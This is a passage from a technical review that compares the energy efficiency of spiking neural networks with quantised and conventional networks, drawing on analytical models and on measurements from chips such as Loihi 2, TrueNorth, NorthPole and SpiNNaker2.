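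*Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) uses a similar scheme with round numbers, in which an addition takes 1 unit of energy, a multiplication 4 and a memory access 5. A multiply-accumulate with its four memory accesses then takes 25 units, and an addition with its three accesses takes 16. In the example with four steps and a 20% firing rate, the spiking network uses 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 units per connection, so its saving shrinks from a factor of 6.4 to about 2.

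In their STEP benchmark, Shen and colleagues also compared spiking networks with a more efficient non-spiking alternative. They tested three transformers, each with about 30 million parameters, and let the quantised one compute bit by bit. Such a network adds a suitably shifted weight for every 1 in an activation's binary code and skips the zeros, so, like a spiking network, it needs no multiplications. An activation of 5, or 101 in binary, takes two additions, while a spiking neuron that represents 5 by its spike count causes five.

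| Transformer | Computation | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 32-bit | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Conventional, quantised | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

The spiking transformer uses 2.5 times less energy than the 32-bit one but 4% more than the quantised one. It uses less energy for computation but more for memory, because it must store a 32-bit potential for each neuron and access it at every time step. The memory figures are consistent with four time steps and 4-bit activations, which would mean 128 bits per neuron for the spiking transformer and 4 for the quantised one.

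A difference of 4% is too small to settle which uses less energy. Shen and colleagues assume that every memory access uses as much energy as one to a large 16-megabyte cache, whereas a neuromorphic chip can keep potentials in small memories beside the neurons. Halving the memory energy would put the spiking transformer ahead, at 14.4 mJ versus 16.4 mJ. However, their memory figures cover only outputs and potentials, not the energy for fetching weights.

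### A quantised twin for each spiking network

In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024, since revised), Yan, Bai and colleagues include the energy used to fetch weights and compare the spiking network with a more principled baseline, a quantised network. A spike count over T steps has T + 1 possible values, which the quantised network can represent in ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ bits, where the brackets mean rounding up. The two networks have the same layout and weights, and differ only in how they represent activations.

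A quantised unit can exactly match a single spiking neuron that has no leak, subtracts its threshold when it fires and never receives more input than it can discharge in one step. The neuron's spike count is then its total weighted input divided by the threshold, rounded down, which the unit can compute directly. Small mismatches can build up across layers, but the matched networks that Yan and colleagues tested generally had similar accuracy.

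The calculations then add up the energy for arithmetic, for fetching weights and for moving activations between a chip's cores, the small blocks that each hold some neurons and their weights. A spiking network fetches each weight once per incoming spike, so the average number of fetches per weight is the number of time steps times the firing rate. With five steps and a 20% firing rate, that is 5 × 0.2 = 1 fetch. A quantised network that never skips anything also fetches each weight once, so the spiking network's sparsity saves no fetches in this case. With 32 steps at the same firing rate, the spiking network would fetch each weight 6.4 times.

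Moving the signals takes even more energy. Yan and colleagues assume 3 pJ to send one spike to a neighbouring core, an average reported for the first version of Intel's Loihi chip. The figure is high because each spike travels as a separate packet with its own address. Data sent in a steady stream doesn't need to be packaged this way, and they measured 0.25 pJ per bit for it. An addition uses about 0.05 pJ in their model, so sending a spike takes about 55 times as much energy as the addition it triggers.

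These figures largely explain the paper's best-known result. With five time steps, the quantised twin uses 3-bit activations and can stream all three bits for 0.75 pJ, a quarter of the energy of one spike. The two networks therefore use equal energy when each spiking neuron averages a quarter of a spike over the five steps, which is a firing rate of 5%. Including arithmetic, weight fetches and membrane potentials raises that rate slightly, to 5.7%, above which the quantised network uses less energy.

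The 5.7% threshold applies to neurons with 4,096 inputs, 4-bit weights and a non-spiking twin in which 80% of activations are zero. The spiking neurons that match the other 20% must each fire between one and five times over the five time steps. The overall firing rate therefore lies between 4% and 20%, and would be 12% if the active values were spread evenly. A rate of 5.7% would require active neurons to fire only 1.4 times on average, so they could rarely reach the higher counts that five steps allow.

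Fewer steps relax the requirement. With 8-bit weights, the threshold is 8.2% for three steps, 12.3% for two and 29.7% for one. The threshold also depends on the energy needed to move data. When Yan and colleagues raised or lowered that figure by half, the five-step threshold ranged from 3.4% to 10.8%. The same change in the energy needed to fetch weights moved it only between 5.4% and 6.1%.

### Firing rates in trained networks

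Yan and colleagues also measured firing rates in trained networks and entered them into their model. On CIFAR-10, a spiking network converted from VGG16, a conventional image network, used 1% less energy than the quantised version when run for three time steps, but its accuracy was only 82.1%. Five steps raised its accuracy to 91.8%, but it then used 41% more energy than the quantised version. On ImageNet, a larger spiking network needed ten steps to reach 78.2% accuracy. Its firing rate was 12.4%, and it used 2.2 times as much energy as the quantised version.

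Language models fire far more often. The next table shows results for a transformer that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| Time steps | Bits in the twin | Firing rate | Spiking accuracy | Spiking energy relative to the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43.3% | 66.5% | 0.996 |
| 3 | 2 | 34.0% | 89.9% | 1.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 31.6% | 91.5% | 2.34 |
| 15 | 4 | 30.4% | 91.6% | 3.76 |

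At such high spike rates, sending each spike separately takes so much energy that both networks use less by streaming all their data. The spiking network then sends one bit per time step, while its non-spiking twin sends only the bits of the binary code. The energy ratio is therefore close to the number of time steps, T, divided by the number of bits. With 15 steps and 4 bits, for example, it is about 15/4 = 3.75. A spiking version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters had a ratio of 3.79 with 15 steps, so the energy penalty did not shrink with model size.

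The firing rate of about 36% that Saunders and colleagues found in their spiking language models can't be compared directly with the 5.7% threshold, because their models use one time step per token and the threshold assumes five per input. With one time step, a spiking neuron transmits a single bit, so the fair comparison is with a conventional network that has 1-bit activations. The first row of the table shows that the two use practically the same energy. Any saving over a standard language model would come from using 1-bit signals, which don't require spiking neurons.

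### Reusing fetched weights

Conventional chips save a lot of energy by reusing data. An image network applies the same weight at many positions, and a server can process many users' requests together, so the chip fetches a weight once and uses it dozens of times. A purely event-driven chip handles each spike as it arrives, fetching the weights for that spike and adding them to the neurons' potentials. When the next spike arrives, it has to fetch the weights again.

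Designers can partly avoid this by having the chip collect the input spikes from all T steps, apply each weight to all of them at once, and only then let the neuron fire. Some existing designs do so, which can cut the number of weight fetches by up to a factor of T. But the neuron then can't respond as soon as a signal arrives, and that immediate response was part of the appeal of event-driven computing.

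Yan and colleagues calculated how much weight reuse matters for a spiking network with four time steps and a 10% firing rate. When the chip processed one input at a time without reuse, the spiking network used less energy than its twin if signals crossed fewer than 0.46 links between cores on average. When both networks processed 64 inputs together and reused the weights, the limit fell to 0.05 links, so almost every signal would have to stay within its core. Reuse across time steps raised the two limits to only 0.67 and 0.08. Published layouts of such networks on neuromorphic chips average between 0.64 and 1.5 links.

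Batching puts spiking networks at a disadvantage because it greatly reduces the energy that both spiking and conventional networks spend fetching weights. Moving activations then dominates energy use, and sending them in a steady flow takes less energy than sending them as spikes. Spiking therefore has better prospects in a sensor or hearing aid that handles a single stream of data than in a data centre, where operators can group requests.

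### Energy relative to capacity

To make the comparison fair, Kranzlmüller and colleagues divide each network's energy by a measure of how complex a function it could represent, instead of matching the number of activation levels. The measure is based on the number of regions into which a network can divide its input space. A conventional network with L layers of w units can create at most 2^(Lw) regions. For a spiking network that reads a series of T values, the limit is 2^(Tw), because its first layer divides the space again at every step.

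Kranzlmüller and colleagues divide energy by the exponent, Lw or Tw, and conclude that conventional networks are more efficient only in specific regimes. One of their standard settings shows what the measure rewards. The input is a series of 100 values, the spiking network has one layer of ten neurons that are silent half the time, and the conventional network has five layers of ten units and reads the whole series at once. Their formulas give:

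| Network | Energy (additions) | Exponent | Energy divided by exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, one layer | 634,600 | 1,000 | 635 |
| Conventional, five layers | 49,650 | 50 | 993 |

The spiking network scores better on the adjusted measure even though it uses almost 13 times as much energy. The extra energy is justified only if the network really has the extra capacity and the task requires it. The exponents are upper limits that real networks may not reach. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues counted the actual regions in small networks with equal limits, the number grew considerably faster with width in the conventional networks than in the spiking ones. The adjusted measure therefore probably overrates spiking networks.

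A recurrent network is a more natural comparison here because it also reads one value at a time. By the same formulas, a conventional recurrent network with one layer of ten units has the same upper limit as the spiking network but uses 1,664,000 units of energy, 2.6 times as much. When data arrives over time, the steps are part of the task rather than overhead from using spikes. However, the conventional networks in this comparison are not quantised and cannot skip zeros, and either improvement would narrow the gap.

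### Checking a 58-fold saving

Some papers report savings far larger than any of these models would predict. In *NEXUS*, Tang (2026) builds ordinary 32-bit arithmetic out of spiking neurons, using each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron with two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 1.5 fires only if both inputs do, so it computes a logical AND. Thousands of these gates form circuits that add and multiply, and the resulting network's outputs match those of a conventional network almost to the last digit. Tang reports that one block of a small transformer would use 58 times less energy on Loihi than on a GPU.

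Tang calculates that figure rather than measuring it, multiplying the number of spikes by 23.6 pJ, a published value for one synaptic operation on Loihi. The block produces 30.7 million spikes, so the total is about 724 microjoules. The table in the paper's first version lists 724 nanojoules, a thousand times less, alongside 42 microjoules for the GPU, which makes the spiking version appear to use 58 times less energy. With the units corrected, it uses about 17 times as much energy as the GPU.

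Other entries in the table support this reading. A circuit that adds two single bits and a carry has 13 neurons and uses 0.153 nanojoules. A 32-bit adder has about 3,348 neurons but supposedly uses only 0.040 nanojoules, roughly a quarter as much. The error seems to begin between those two rows and to affect all the larger circuits below them.

Even the corrected figure may be too low. The table assigns 4.2 million neurons to a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, or 64 neurons for each of its 65,536 weights. But Tang puts a single 32-bit multiplier at about 4,089 neurons.

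The energy models show why a large saving was unlikely. At the 5.7% threshold, a neuron sends on average fewer than 0.3 spikes over five steps, whereas Tang counts about 2,000 spikes for a single multiplication. The design shows that spiking neurons can do exact arithmetic, but without the sparse activity that would make them efficient.

### Conditions in which spiking wins

The 5.7% threshold depends on the large amount of energy needed to send a spike, which chip designers can reduce. Yan and colleagues recalculated the energy of 12 versions of VGG16, with three to eight time steps, while varying how much more energy it takes to send a bit as a spike than as part of a stream.

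| Cost of a spike relative to a streamed bit | Spiking energy relative to the twin | Spiking wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59–0.87 | 12 of 12 |
| 4 | 0.54–1.02 | 11 of 12 |
| 12, the standard assumption | 0.99–2.27 | 1 of 12 |
| 64 | 1.32–2.28 | 0 of 12 |

The standard assumption combines the energy a 2018 chip uses for spikes with the energy for streaming that Yan and colleagues measured on different hardware. A newer chip that uses less energy for routing could reverse the result for these image networks without any change to the networks. Several recent accelerators for spiking networks are designed to reduce routing energy. Language models would benefit less because their high firing rates leave few silent neurons to skip.

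Another option is to send fewer spikes. With a timing code, each active neuron fires only once, so a large number takes no more energy to send than a small one. When Yan and colleagues applied such a code to the same image networks, the spiking version used less energy in five of six cases on CIFAR-10, with savings of up to 34%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it used less energy in two of six. They derived these spikes from recorded activations and did not test whether a network using the code would keep its accuracy.

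Networks can also be trained to spike less. Yan and colleagues recommend at most five steps and a firing rate below about 5.7%, and suggest penalising spikes during training or removing unneeded connections. But the settings that save energy often lower accuracy, as the results for VGG16 and the language models show.

### Computing more but finishing sooner

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Latency and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Spiking Neural Networks*, argue that spiking networks aren't always slow, even though they process each input over several steps. Their system, Falcon, recognises spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". They compare a spiking network that takes seven steps with a quantised network that processes 3-bit activations one bit at a time, so each layer needs seven rounds of work in the spiking network and only three in the quantised network.

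The spiking network can catch up by overlapping its layers. A quantised unit must process all three bits before it can pass on a result, but a spiking neuron can fire after its first step, so the next layer can start immediately. If a network has ten layers and each bit or step takes one unit of time, the quantised network needs 10 × 3 = 30 units. In the spiking network, each layer starts one unit after the previous one, so the last layer starts after 9 units and finishes after 16.

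Real networks overlap less neatly, partly because attention needs complete values before it can compare them. In the Falcon model, the fastest spiking version is 1.13 times as fast as the quantised network (115.8 microseconds versus 130.9), but it classifies slightly fewer commands correctly (96.11% versus 96.68%). Without overlap, the spiking network matches the quantised network's accuracy but takes 252.4 microseconds.

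Accuracy drops because a neuron may fire before it has received all its input, and the spike can't be undone if a later signal would have cancelled the earlier ones. Waiting longer lets more input arrive, but Yan, Zhu and colleagues prove that it can make the network both slower and less accurate. A short delay can preserve the number of spikes while changing when they arrive, which may push a neuron in the next layer over its threshold. The researchers therefore search for a suitable delay for each layer and then retrain the network. A version that balances speed and accuracy takes 119.6 microseconds and scores 96.31%.

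These times also come from a model, here of a chip that does part of its arithmetic with analogue currents. The result depends on the rival processing one bit at a time, since hardware that handled all three bits at once wouldn't need three rounds. Finishing one command sooner also doesn't mean the chip can process more commands per second.

The study's energy estimates differ widely depending on the method. Counting arithmetic operations gives 0.014 millijoules per command for the balanced version. A fuller model of the chip gives 0.75 millijoules, about 53 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the analogue arrays and their supporting circuits. The two estimates assume different hardware, so energy left out of the smaller one doesn't explain the whole difference, but the smaller number alone is a poor guide to how much energy this chip would use.

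### What the models leave out

Even the fuller models omit some energy use. Yan and colleagues leave out control energy, which a chip uses to schedule work and decide which signal goes first. They expect this omission to favour spiking slightly, because event-driven chips may need more control energy. They also use average firing rates, which hide differences between layers and sudden bursts of spikes that can clog the links between cores.

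Fono and colleagues' formula leaves out the energy used for communication between cores. It also leaves out static power, which a chip draws whenever it is switched on. Static power could matter a great deal for devices that spend most of their time waiting for input, and it is one reason researchers also need measurements on real chips.

Zhao and colleagues are unusually careful about such gaps. They estimate that their spiking BERT sends 0.8 spikes per neuron for each input, compared with 1.2 and 3.2 in two earlier spiking language models. But they don't claim an energy advantage over conventional networks, because a spike count leaves out weight storage, memory traffic and the circuits that would have to measure spike times precisely. On digital chips, these can account for most of the energy used, and they don't use less when neurons fire less.

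All these energy models cover only running a trained network. A spiking language model trained from scratch would save energy overall only if the energy it saved in use exceeded the extra energy needed to train it.

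## Measurements on neuromorphic chips

Measurements on real chips include overheads that calculations often leave out, such as communication between chips. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put one of a language model's 24 blocks on a single Loihi 2 chip and estimated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules (mJ) per generated token. When they ran all 24 blocks, one to a chip, they measured 405 mJ, almost seven times as much. The model generated 41.5 tokens a second instead of the expected 71, and the system drew about 17 watts instead of 4. The estimate included the idle power of chips waiting their turn, but not the communication between them.

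### A language model on Loihi 2

Loihi 2, the chip in Intel's Hala Point machine, has 120 cores, each with its own memory. A short program sets how each neuron behaves, so the neurons don't have to spike. They can also send integers of up to 32 bits, and Abreu and colleagues used this to run a non-spiking network.

The model has 370 million parameters and is called MatMul-free because it avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. Each large weight matrix contains only the values −c, 0 and c, so the chip adds, subtracts or skips each input, then multiplies the total by c. With inputs 5, 3 and 2 and weights c, 0 and −c, the result is (5 − 2)c = 3c. About 35% of the weights are zero. The model replaces attention with a running state of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

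The table compares it with models running on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for devices, and Nvidia's H100, a large data-centre GPU. Each system handled one request at a time. The figures for writing are each system's best at any text length.

| Hardware | Model | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: mJ per token | Reading 16,000 tokens: tokens per second | Reading: mJ per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
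| Loihi 2, 24 chips | MatMul-free, 370 million parameters | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Jetson | Qwen2.5 transformer, 500 million | 15.4 | 785 | 3,617 | 5.3 |
| H100 | MatMul-free, 370 million | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| H100 | transformer, 370 million | 22.9 | 5,500 | 60,500 | 3.8 |

Loihi 2 generated text three times as fast as an H100 running the same model and used 1/24 as much energy. But the H100 processed a long prompt almost 13 times as fast as Loihi 2, using a quarter of the energy.

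The reversal happens because generating a single piece of text leaves a large GPU almost idle. Each token depends on the one before, so the H100 can work on only one at a time. At two operations per weight for each token, generating 13.5 tokens a second takes about 10 billion operations a second. The H100 can do around a million billion, so it was using roughly 0.001% of its capacity while drawing about 130 watts.

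A prompt is known in advance, so the H100 GPU can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. It processed prompt tokens more than 6,000 times as fast as it generated new ones. Loihi 2 also speeds up, because its chips can work on successive tokens at once, but only by a factor of 160. On a 500-token prompt, Loihi 2 used less energy than the H100, 3.7 mJ per token against 6.1. The H100 becomes more energy-efficient at a prompt length somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens.

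The H100 generated text at only 13.5 tokens a second, which is suspiciously slow even for one user. The model's weights take up about 0.74 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can read that much memory more than 2,000 times a second. The chip was probably idle most of the time while software launched one small operation after another. Better software would narrow the gap, and so would serving many users at once, as data centres do.

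Abreu and colleagues also understate one of their results. They report that their model used at least 14 times less energy on Loihi 2 than on the H100, but their table gives 24 to 25 times less, depending on the length of the text. The figure of 14 fits a comparison with the transformer on the H100, which used 5,500 mJ against 405 mJ for their model on Loihi 2. The threefold speed advantage they also report does compare the same model on both chips. Loihi 2 was less than twice as fast as the transformer on the H100.

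The Jetson is the more sensible comparison, since both it and Loihi 2 could go into a device that serves one person. Loihi 2 was almost three times as fast and used about half the energy. Part of this advantage may come from Loihi 2 storing its weights in eight bits, while the Jetson ran its models with 16-bit numbers.

The Loihi 2 figures are also for an incomplete model, without the layers that translate tokens into numbers and back. In a preliminary test, the output layer alone took up seven more chips, but Abreu and colleagues expect later optimisations to outweigh the extra power. They call the figures estimates in the main text, although they explain in an appendix that they measured the power of the 24-chip version directly.

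The MatMul-free model is also less capable, averaging 39.6% on six language tests where Qwen averaged 51.1% and random guessing would give about 33%. Most of the gap between the models probably comes from training, because the MatMul-free model's designers also trained a transformer of the same size as a baseline, and it scored only 41.1%. Abreu and colleagues expect that Qwen's training procedure would bring the MatMul-free model to a similar level. Until someone trains it that way, the twofold energy saving comes with a much weaker model.

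### From TrueNorth to NorthPole

IBM built a spiking chip and then a non-spiking one with largely the same team. The first, TrueNorth, appeared in 2014. It had a million spiking neurons and 256 million synapses across 4,096 cores, each with its own memory, and typically drew about 70 milliwatts. In its first demonstration, it detected people and vehicles in 30-frame-per-second video while drawing 63 milliwatts.

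EDACafe (2019) gives the team's efficiency figures as 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt for a typical network, and 400 billion for one with high firing rates and many active synapses. These equal about 22 and 2.5 picojoules per operation, respectively. The busier network probably uses less energy per operation because it spreads the chip's fixed power over more operations. Energy per operation falls as activity rises, even though total energy goes up, which is awkward for spiking networks because they are supposed to save energy by firing rarely.

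The team also compared TrueNorth with a general-purpose processor simulating the same spiking network, and the chip used 176,000 times less energy per synaptic event. That comparison is fair for neuroscientists who want to simulate spikes, but an engineer who wanted to find cars in a video would have run a conventional network on the processor instead.

Training networks for TrueNorth was hard because the chip used spikes and allowed only a few discrete weight values and a limited number of inputs per neuron. Its developers trained a network of continuous probabilities and then translated it into spikes. By 2016 they were running convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on TrueNorth at 1,200 to 2,600 frames a second with 25 to 275 milliwatts. The networks' accuracy approached the best of the time on eight fairly small datasets.

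By then IBM had begun designing TrueNorth's successor. Modha (2023), in *NorthPole*, dates the idea to May 2015 and says the main motive was to dramatically cut TrueNorth's capital cost (the cost of the hardware, not the electricity). The new chip keeps memory beside the computing circuits but passes ordinary low-precision numbers between its units.

| | TrueNorth | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2014 | 2023 |
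| Signals | spikes | 2-, 4- or 8-bit numbers |
| Transistors | 5.4 billion | 22 billion |
| Cores | 4,096 | 256 |
| Speed | neurons update 1,000 times a second | 400 million clock cycles a second |
| Power | about 0.07 watts | 74 watts when classifying photographs |

Modha doesn't discuss spikes in this account, so the reason given here for dropping them is partly inferred. The argument is that the brain's chemistry suits many slow analogue neurons, each wired to a fixed set of weights, while silicon suits fewer, faster digital ones, so copying the brain's arrangement wastes silicon. NorthPole stores each weight once and sends it to whichever core needs it, so the same circuits can process one layer after another.

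Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware* quotes the team as saying that NorthPole does 3,000 times more computation than TrueNorth with only four times as many transistors. That is 750 times more per transistor. NorthPole's power figure in the table is about 1,000 times higher, so computation per watt rose only about threefold. Both ratios are rough, and Neural Loop considers the comparison unfair because the chips had different goals. Still, the ratios fit Modha's explanation. TrueNorth already used little power, but it did very little computation for its expensive silicon.

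Training was probably another reason. Engineers can train a network by backpropagation with low-precision numbers and run it on NorthPole without converting it to spikes. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024) lists ten principles behind the chip's design. They include low precision, memory near the computing circuits and brain-inspired networks for moving data, but not spikes. By November 2025, the team was driven "not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture, as Modha (2025) put it in *PNAS*.

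### What NorthPole gains without spikes

IBM's main test of its NorthPole chip used the image network ResNet-50. According to *Neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time*, the 2023 paper that introduced the chip, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12-nanometre process. Its latency was 22 times lower, and it did five times as much work per transistor. StatNano (2023) identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100, which dates from 2017.

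NorthPole's lead is smaller against a newer GPU. Neural Loop lists Nvidia's A100 at 30,814 images a second and 400 watts, or 77 images per joule. IBM later built NorthPole into a compact module that classified 40,300 images a second on 65.9 watts, or 611 images per joule. That is about eight times as many per joule as the A100, even though NorthPole is made with an older process. Unlike NorthPole, the A100 can also train networks.

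On language models, the operating point matters more than the choice of GPU. Modha (2024) reports that a NorthPole server running a 3-billion-parameter model generated 28,356 tokens per second in total, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. When the GPUs also had to respond quickly, NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the best of them. GPUs respond quickly by processing few requests at once, the same condition in which the H100 did so badly against Loihi 2. When the GPUs ran at high energy efficiency instead, NorthPole's advantage was in speed, with 46.9 times lower latency per token.

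Keeping all of a model's weights on-chip takes many chips. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) filled a rack with 288 NorthPole cards that together draw 30 kilowatts. The rack runs three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, with up to 96 cards per copy. A single H100 has enough memory for the whole model, though most of the model is stored outside the processor.

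In return, each user of the rack gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds. With 28 users, the rack produces about 10,000 tokens a second, or 30,000 if each copy serves 28 users. At full power it would use between 1 and 3 joules per token. Loihi 2 used 0.4 joules per token, but for a model with about a twentieth of the parameters, so NorthPole uses roughly a third to a ninth as much energy per parameter. NorthPole benefits from 4-bit arithmetic and from serving many users at once. Even so, the comparison is no evidence that Loihi 2, the chip designed for spikes, handles language models better.

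### A general-purpose cluster against Loihi

Specialised chips may not be necessary even for spiking networks. In the ETH Zurich doctoral thesis *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions*, Scheffler (2026) adapted a cluster of eight small general-purpose processor cores to run spiking networks.

An ordinary processor is bad at adding up the weights for inputs that have spiked, because those weights are scattered in memory. If inputs 3, 40 and 97 have just spiked, the processor has to read each number, work out where the matching weight is stored, fetch that weight and add it. The inner loop takes seven instructions per spike, and only one of them is the addition. Scheffler's extension reads the list of spikes and delivers the weights to the arithmetic unit in a steady stream, which leaves only the addition. On a spiking image network, the arithmetic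 units did useful work 52% of the time, up from 9.3%. The network ran 5.5 times as fast and used 3.3 times less energy.

Scheffler then compared the cluster with specialised processors on one layer of that network over 500 time steps. The thesis reports the cluster's times, and the other two can be calculated from the speed ratios it reports.

| Processor | Time for the layer |
|---|---|
| Cluster without the extension, 16-bit numbers | 2,249 ms |
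| Intel's first Loihi | about 510 ms |
| Cluster with the extension, 16-bit numbers | 391 ms |
| Cluster with the extension, 8-bit numbers | 217 ms |
| LSMCore, a specialised 4-bit spiking processor | about 46 ms |

The cluster ran 1.3 times as fast as Loihi with 16-bit numbers and 2.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. LSMCore was much faster than either. But with 8-bit numbers, the cluster used 4.4 times less energy than LSMCore, the most efficient of the specialised designs.

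This is weaker evidence than a measurement, because the spiking results come from Scheffler's detailed simulation of the cluster's circuits. The thesis also describes a real 432-core chip with the same extension, but the spiking results don't come from that chip. The comparison uses the 2018 version of Loihi, not Loihi 2. The manufacturing processes also differ, at 12 nanometres for the cluster, 14 for Loihi and 40 for LSMCore. Scheffler argues that the cluster's more precise arithmetic makes up for some of this difference.

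The result still matters for the case for neuromorphic hardware, because a modest addition to a general-purpose processor captured much of the benefit of skipping silent neurons. The addition also speeds up physics simulations and control problems, so a manufacturer could spread its cost over many more customers.

### Sensors and control

Neuromorphic chips have their best chance in small devices that monitor or control something continuously, as the energy calculations suggest. The network in such a device is often small enough to fit beside the computing circuits, and much of the time nothing happens.

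The largest measured ratios come from a controller on SpiNNaker2, the successor to Manchester's SpiNNaker. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Nourse and Quinn (2026) designed a spiking network that produces repeating movement patterns, which could drive a robot's legs or make a sensor scan from side to side. One group of neurons forms a ring, and each neuron in it stands for an angle. The active neuron keeps itself firing and suppresses the rest until a second group passes the activity to its neighbour. A third group sets the distance from the centre. Nourse and Quinn could make the network trace a five-petalled flower by adjusting the signals to these groups. They calculated the main connections from formulas instead of training them.

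They ran 150 steps with rings of 4 to 512 neurons on three kinds of hardware:

| Hardware | Time per step | Energy for 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2, one chip | 5–12 microseconds | 0.3–0.8 mJ |
| Intel Core i5 desktop processor | 1.1–2.4 milliseconds | 2,100–2,600 mJ |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 GPU | 2.4 milliseconds | 15,000–18,000 mJ |

SpiNNaker2 used thousands of times less energy than the desktop processor and tens of thousands of times less than the GPU. The GPU drew roughly 100 times as much power as SpiNNaker2 and took 200 to 480 times as long, so time accounts for more of their energy gap than power does.

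That delay can't come from the arithmetic, because the GPU needed 2.4 milliseconds per step whether the ring had 4 neurons or 512. Even the largest ring has only about 262,000 connections, which a processor doing 10 billion operations a second could process in 26 microseconds. Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they didn't optimise the code for each machine. They expect the relative advantage to persist, but efficient code could make it far smaller.

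The energy figures for SpiNNaker2 also leave out interfacing, which means preparing and loading the network and reading back the results. SpiNNaker2 used 10 to 100 times as much energy for interfacing as the other machines did, and in these short runs interfacing used far more energy than the computation. This overhead would matter little for a robot that loads its controller once and runs it for months. However, Nourse and Quinn calculated the running energy by multiplying the session's total energy by the share of time spent running. If the chip draws more power when computing than when loading, the true running energy is higher than their figure.

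Idle power would matter more in an actual robot. If the robot needs one step every millisecond, SpiNNaker2 finishes each step in about a hundredth of that time and then sits idle, so the robot's battery life depends mostly on the chip's idle power. This can't be tested yet because the system's software can't run these neurons in a loop that responds to sensors. The inputs have to be stored in advance, which takes so much memory that the ring is limited to 35 neurons in a run of 5,000 steps.

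A much simpler conventional program can trace the same flower by increasing an angle at each step and looking up the radius, which takes a handful of operations on a cheap microcontroller. Nourse and Quinn say that converting classical controllers into spikes brings little benefit, because modern low-power processors already run the originals quickly and efficiently. They argue for the ring because it allows richer behaviour, with separate control of speed and radius at every angle. Comparing it with a microcontroller doing the same job would show how much overhead that control adds.

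The Loihi 2 language model is a second, less typical recent example. For a voice assistant on a phone or robot, the delay before the first word matters as much as the total speed. With a 500-token prompt, Abreu and colleagues reported a delay of 99 milliseconds on Loihi 2 and 659 milliseconds on the Jetson, which ran a similar-sized transformer. Loihi 2 used about half the energy to generate text, a much smaller saving than those reported for SpiNNaker2. Much of the difference is probably because the Jetson was running an optimised conventional model rather than simulating other hardware.

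The spiking chip TrueNorth, paired with an event camera, could estimate the speed and direction of moving objects on an estimated 80 milliwatts or less, including the camera. Akopyan shows NorthPole, a non-spiking chip, detecting objects in video from two ordinary cameras in real time while drawing under 5 watts. The tasks are too different to rank the chips, but TrueNorth's power use could suit a small battery.

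### Gains from spikes and gains from memory

Neither NorthPole nor the Loihi 2 language model uses a spiking network, so spikes can't explain their energy savings. Most of the savings probably come from placing memory beside the computing circuits, which avoids fetching every weight from a separate memory chip for each token or image. Low-precision numbers also help, and conventional chips can use them without any redesign. The Loihi 2 model's energy use stays constant as the text grows because its state has a fixed size, and it also stayed constant when the same model ran on the H100.

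SpiNNaker2 is the only case here where spikes may contribute a lot. In the largest ring, only one neuron in 512 is active at a time, so the firing rate is well under the 5.7% below which calculations favour a spiking network over a quantised one. But SpiNNaker2 also has its memory beside its 152 processor cores. The experiment changed the chip, software and memory layout together and kept the spikes in every version, so it did not isolate their effect.

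Scheffler's comparison has the same limitation, since every processor in it ran a spiking network. To isolate the effect of spikes, researchers would have to measure a spiking and a non-spiking network on the same chip at equal accuracy. Loihi 2 would suit this test because its neurons can send either single spikes or whole numbers.

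## Hardware, software and money

Deep learning may have outpaced spiking networks because hardware that suited it was already cheap and widely available. If so, the record of spiking networks is weak evidence of what they could have achieved with equally good chips, software and funding.

### How video games paid for GPUs

A video game redraws the screen dozens of times a second, and much of the work consists of one small calculation repeated for a huge number of points. To turn an object, the program multiplies the position of each of its corners by the same matrix. A quarter turn, for example, moves the point (2, 1) to

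(0 × 2 − 1 × 1, 1 × 2 + 0 × 1) = (−1, 2)

In 3D graphics, each corner of a shape can be processed independently, so chip makers designed GPUs with hundreds, and later thousands, of simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Gamers bought them in large numbers, and the sales paid for the next generation of chips.

A layer of a conventional network needs the same kind of arithmetic with a much larger matrix. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it practical to run such calculations on its GPUs, which had a large advantage over ordinary processors. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google's DistBelief system trained networks on tens of thousands of processor cores in 2012, while AlexNet needed two GPUs that same year.

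AlexNet's victory led companies to buy GPUs for deep learning, which gave Nvidia a reason to add circuits for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers. Google announced its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, in 2016. Free software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch calculated derivatives automatically, so researchers could try new designs without writing GPU code. Cheaper computation allowed larger networks, which performed better, and their success brought in money for better chips and software.

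Spiking networks benefited less from GPUs than deep learning did. *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025), an overview of the field, calls GPUs the primary computing resource for many applications of spiking networks. But a GPU normally saves no work when a neuron stays silent, because it stores the missing spike as a 0 and still multiplies the weights by it.

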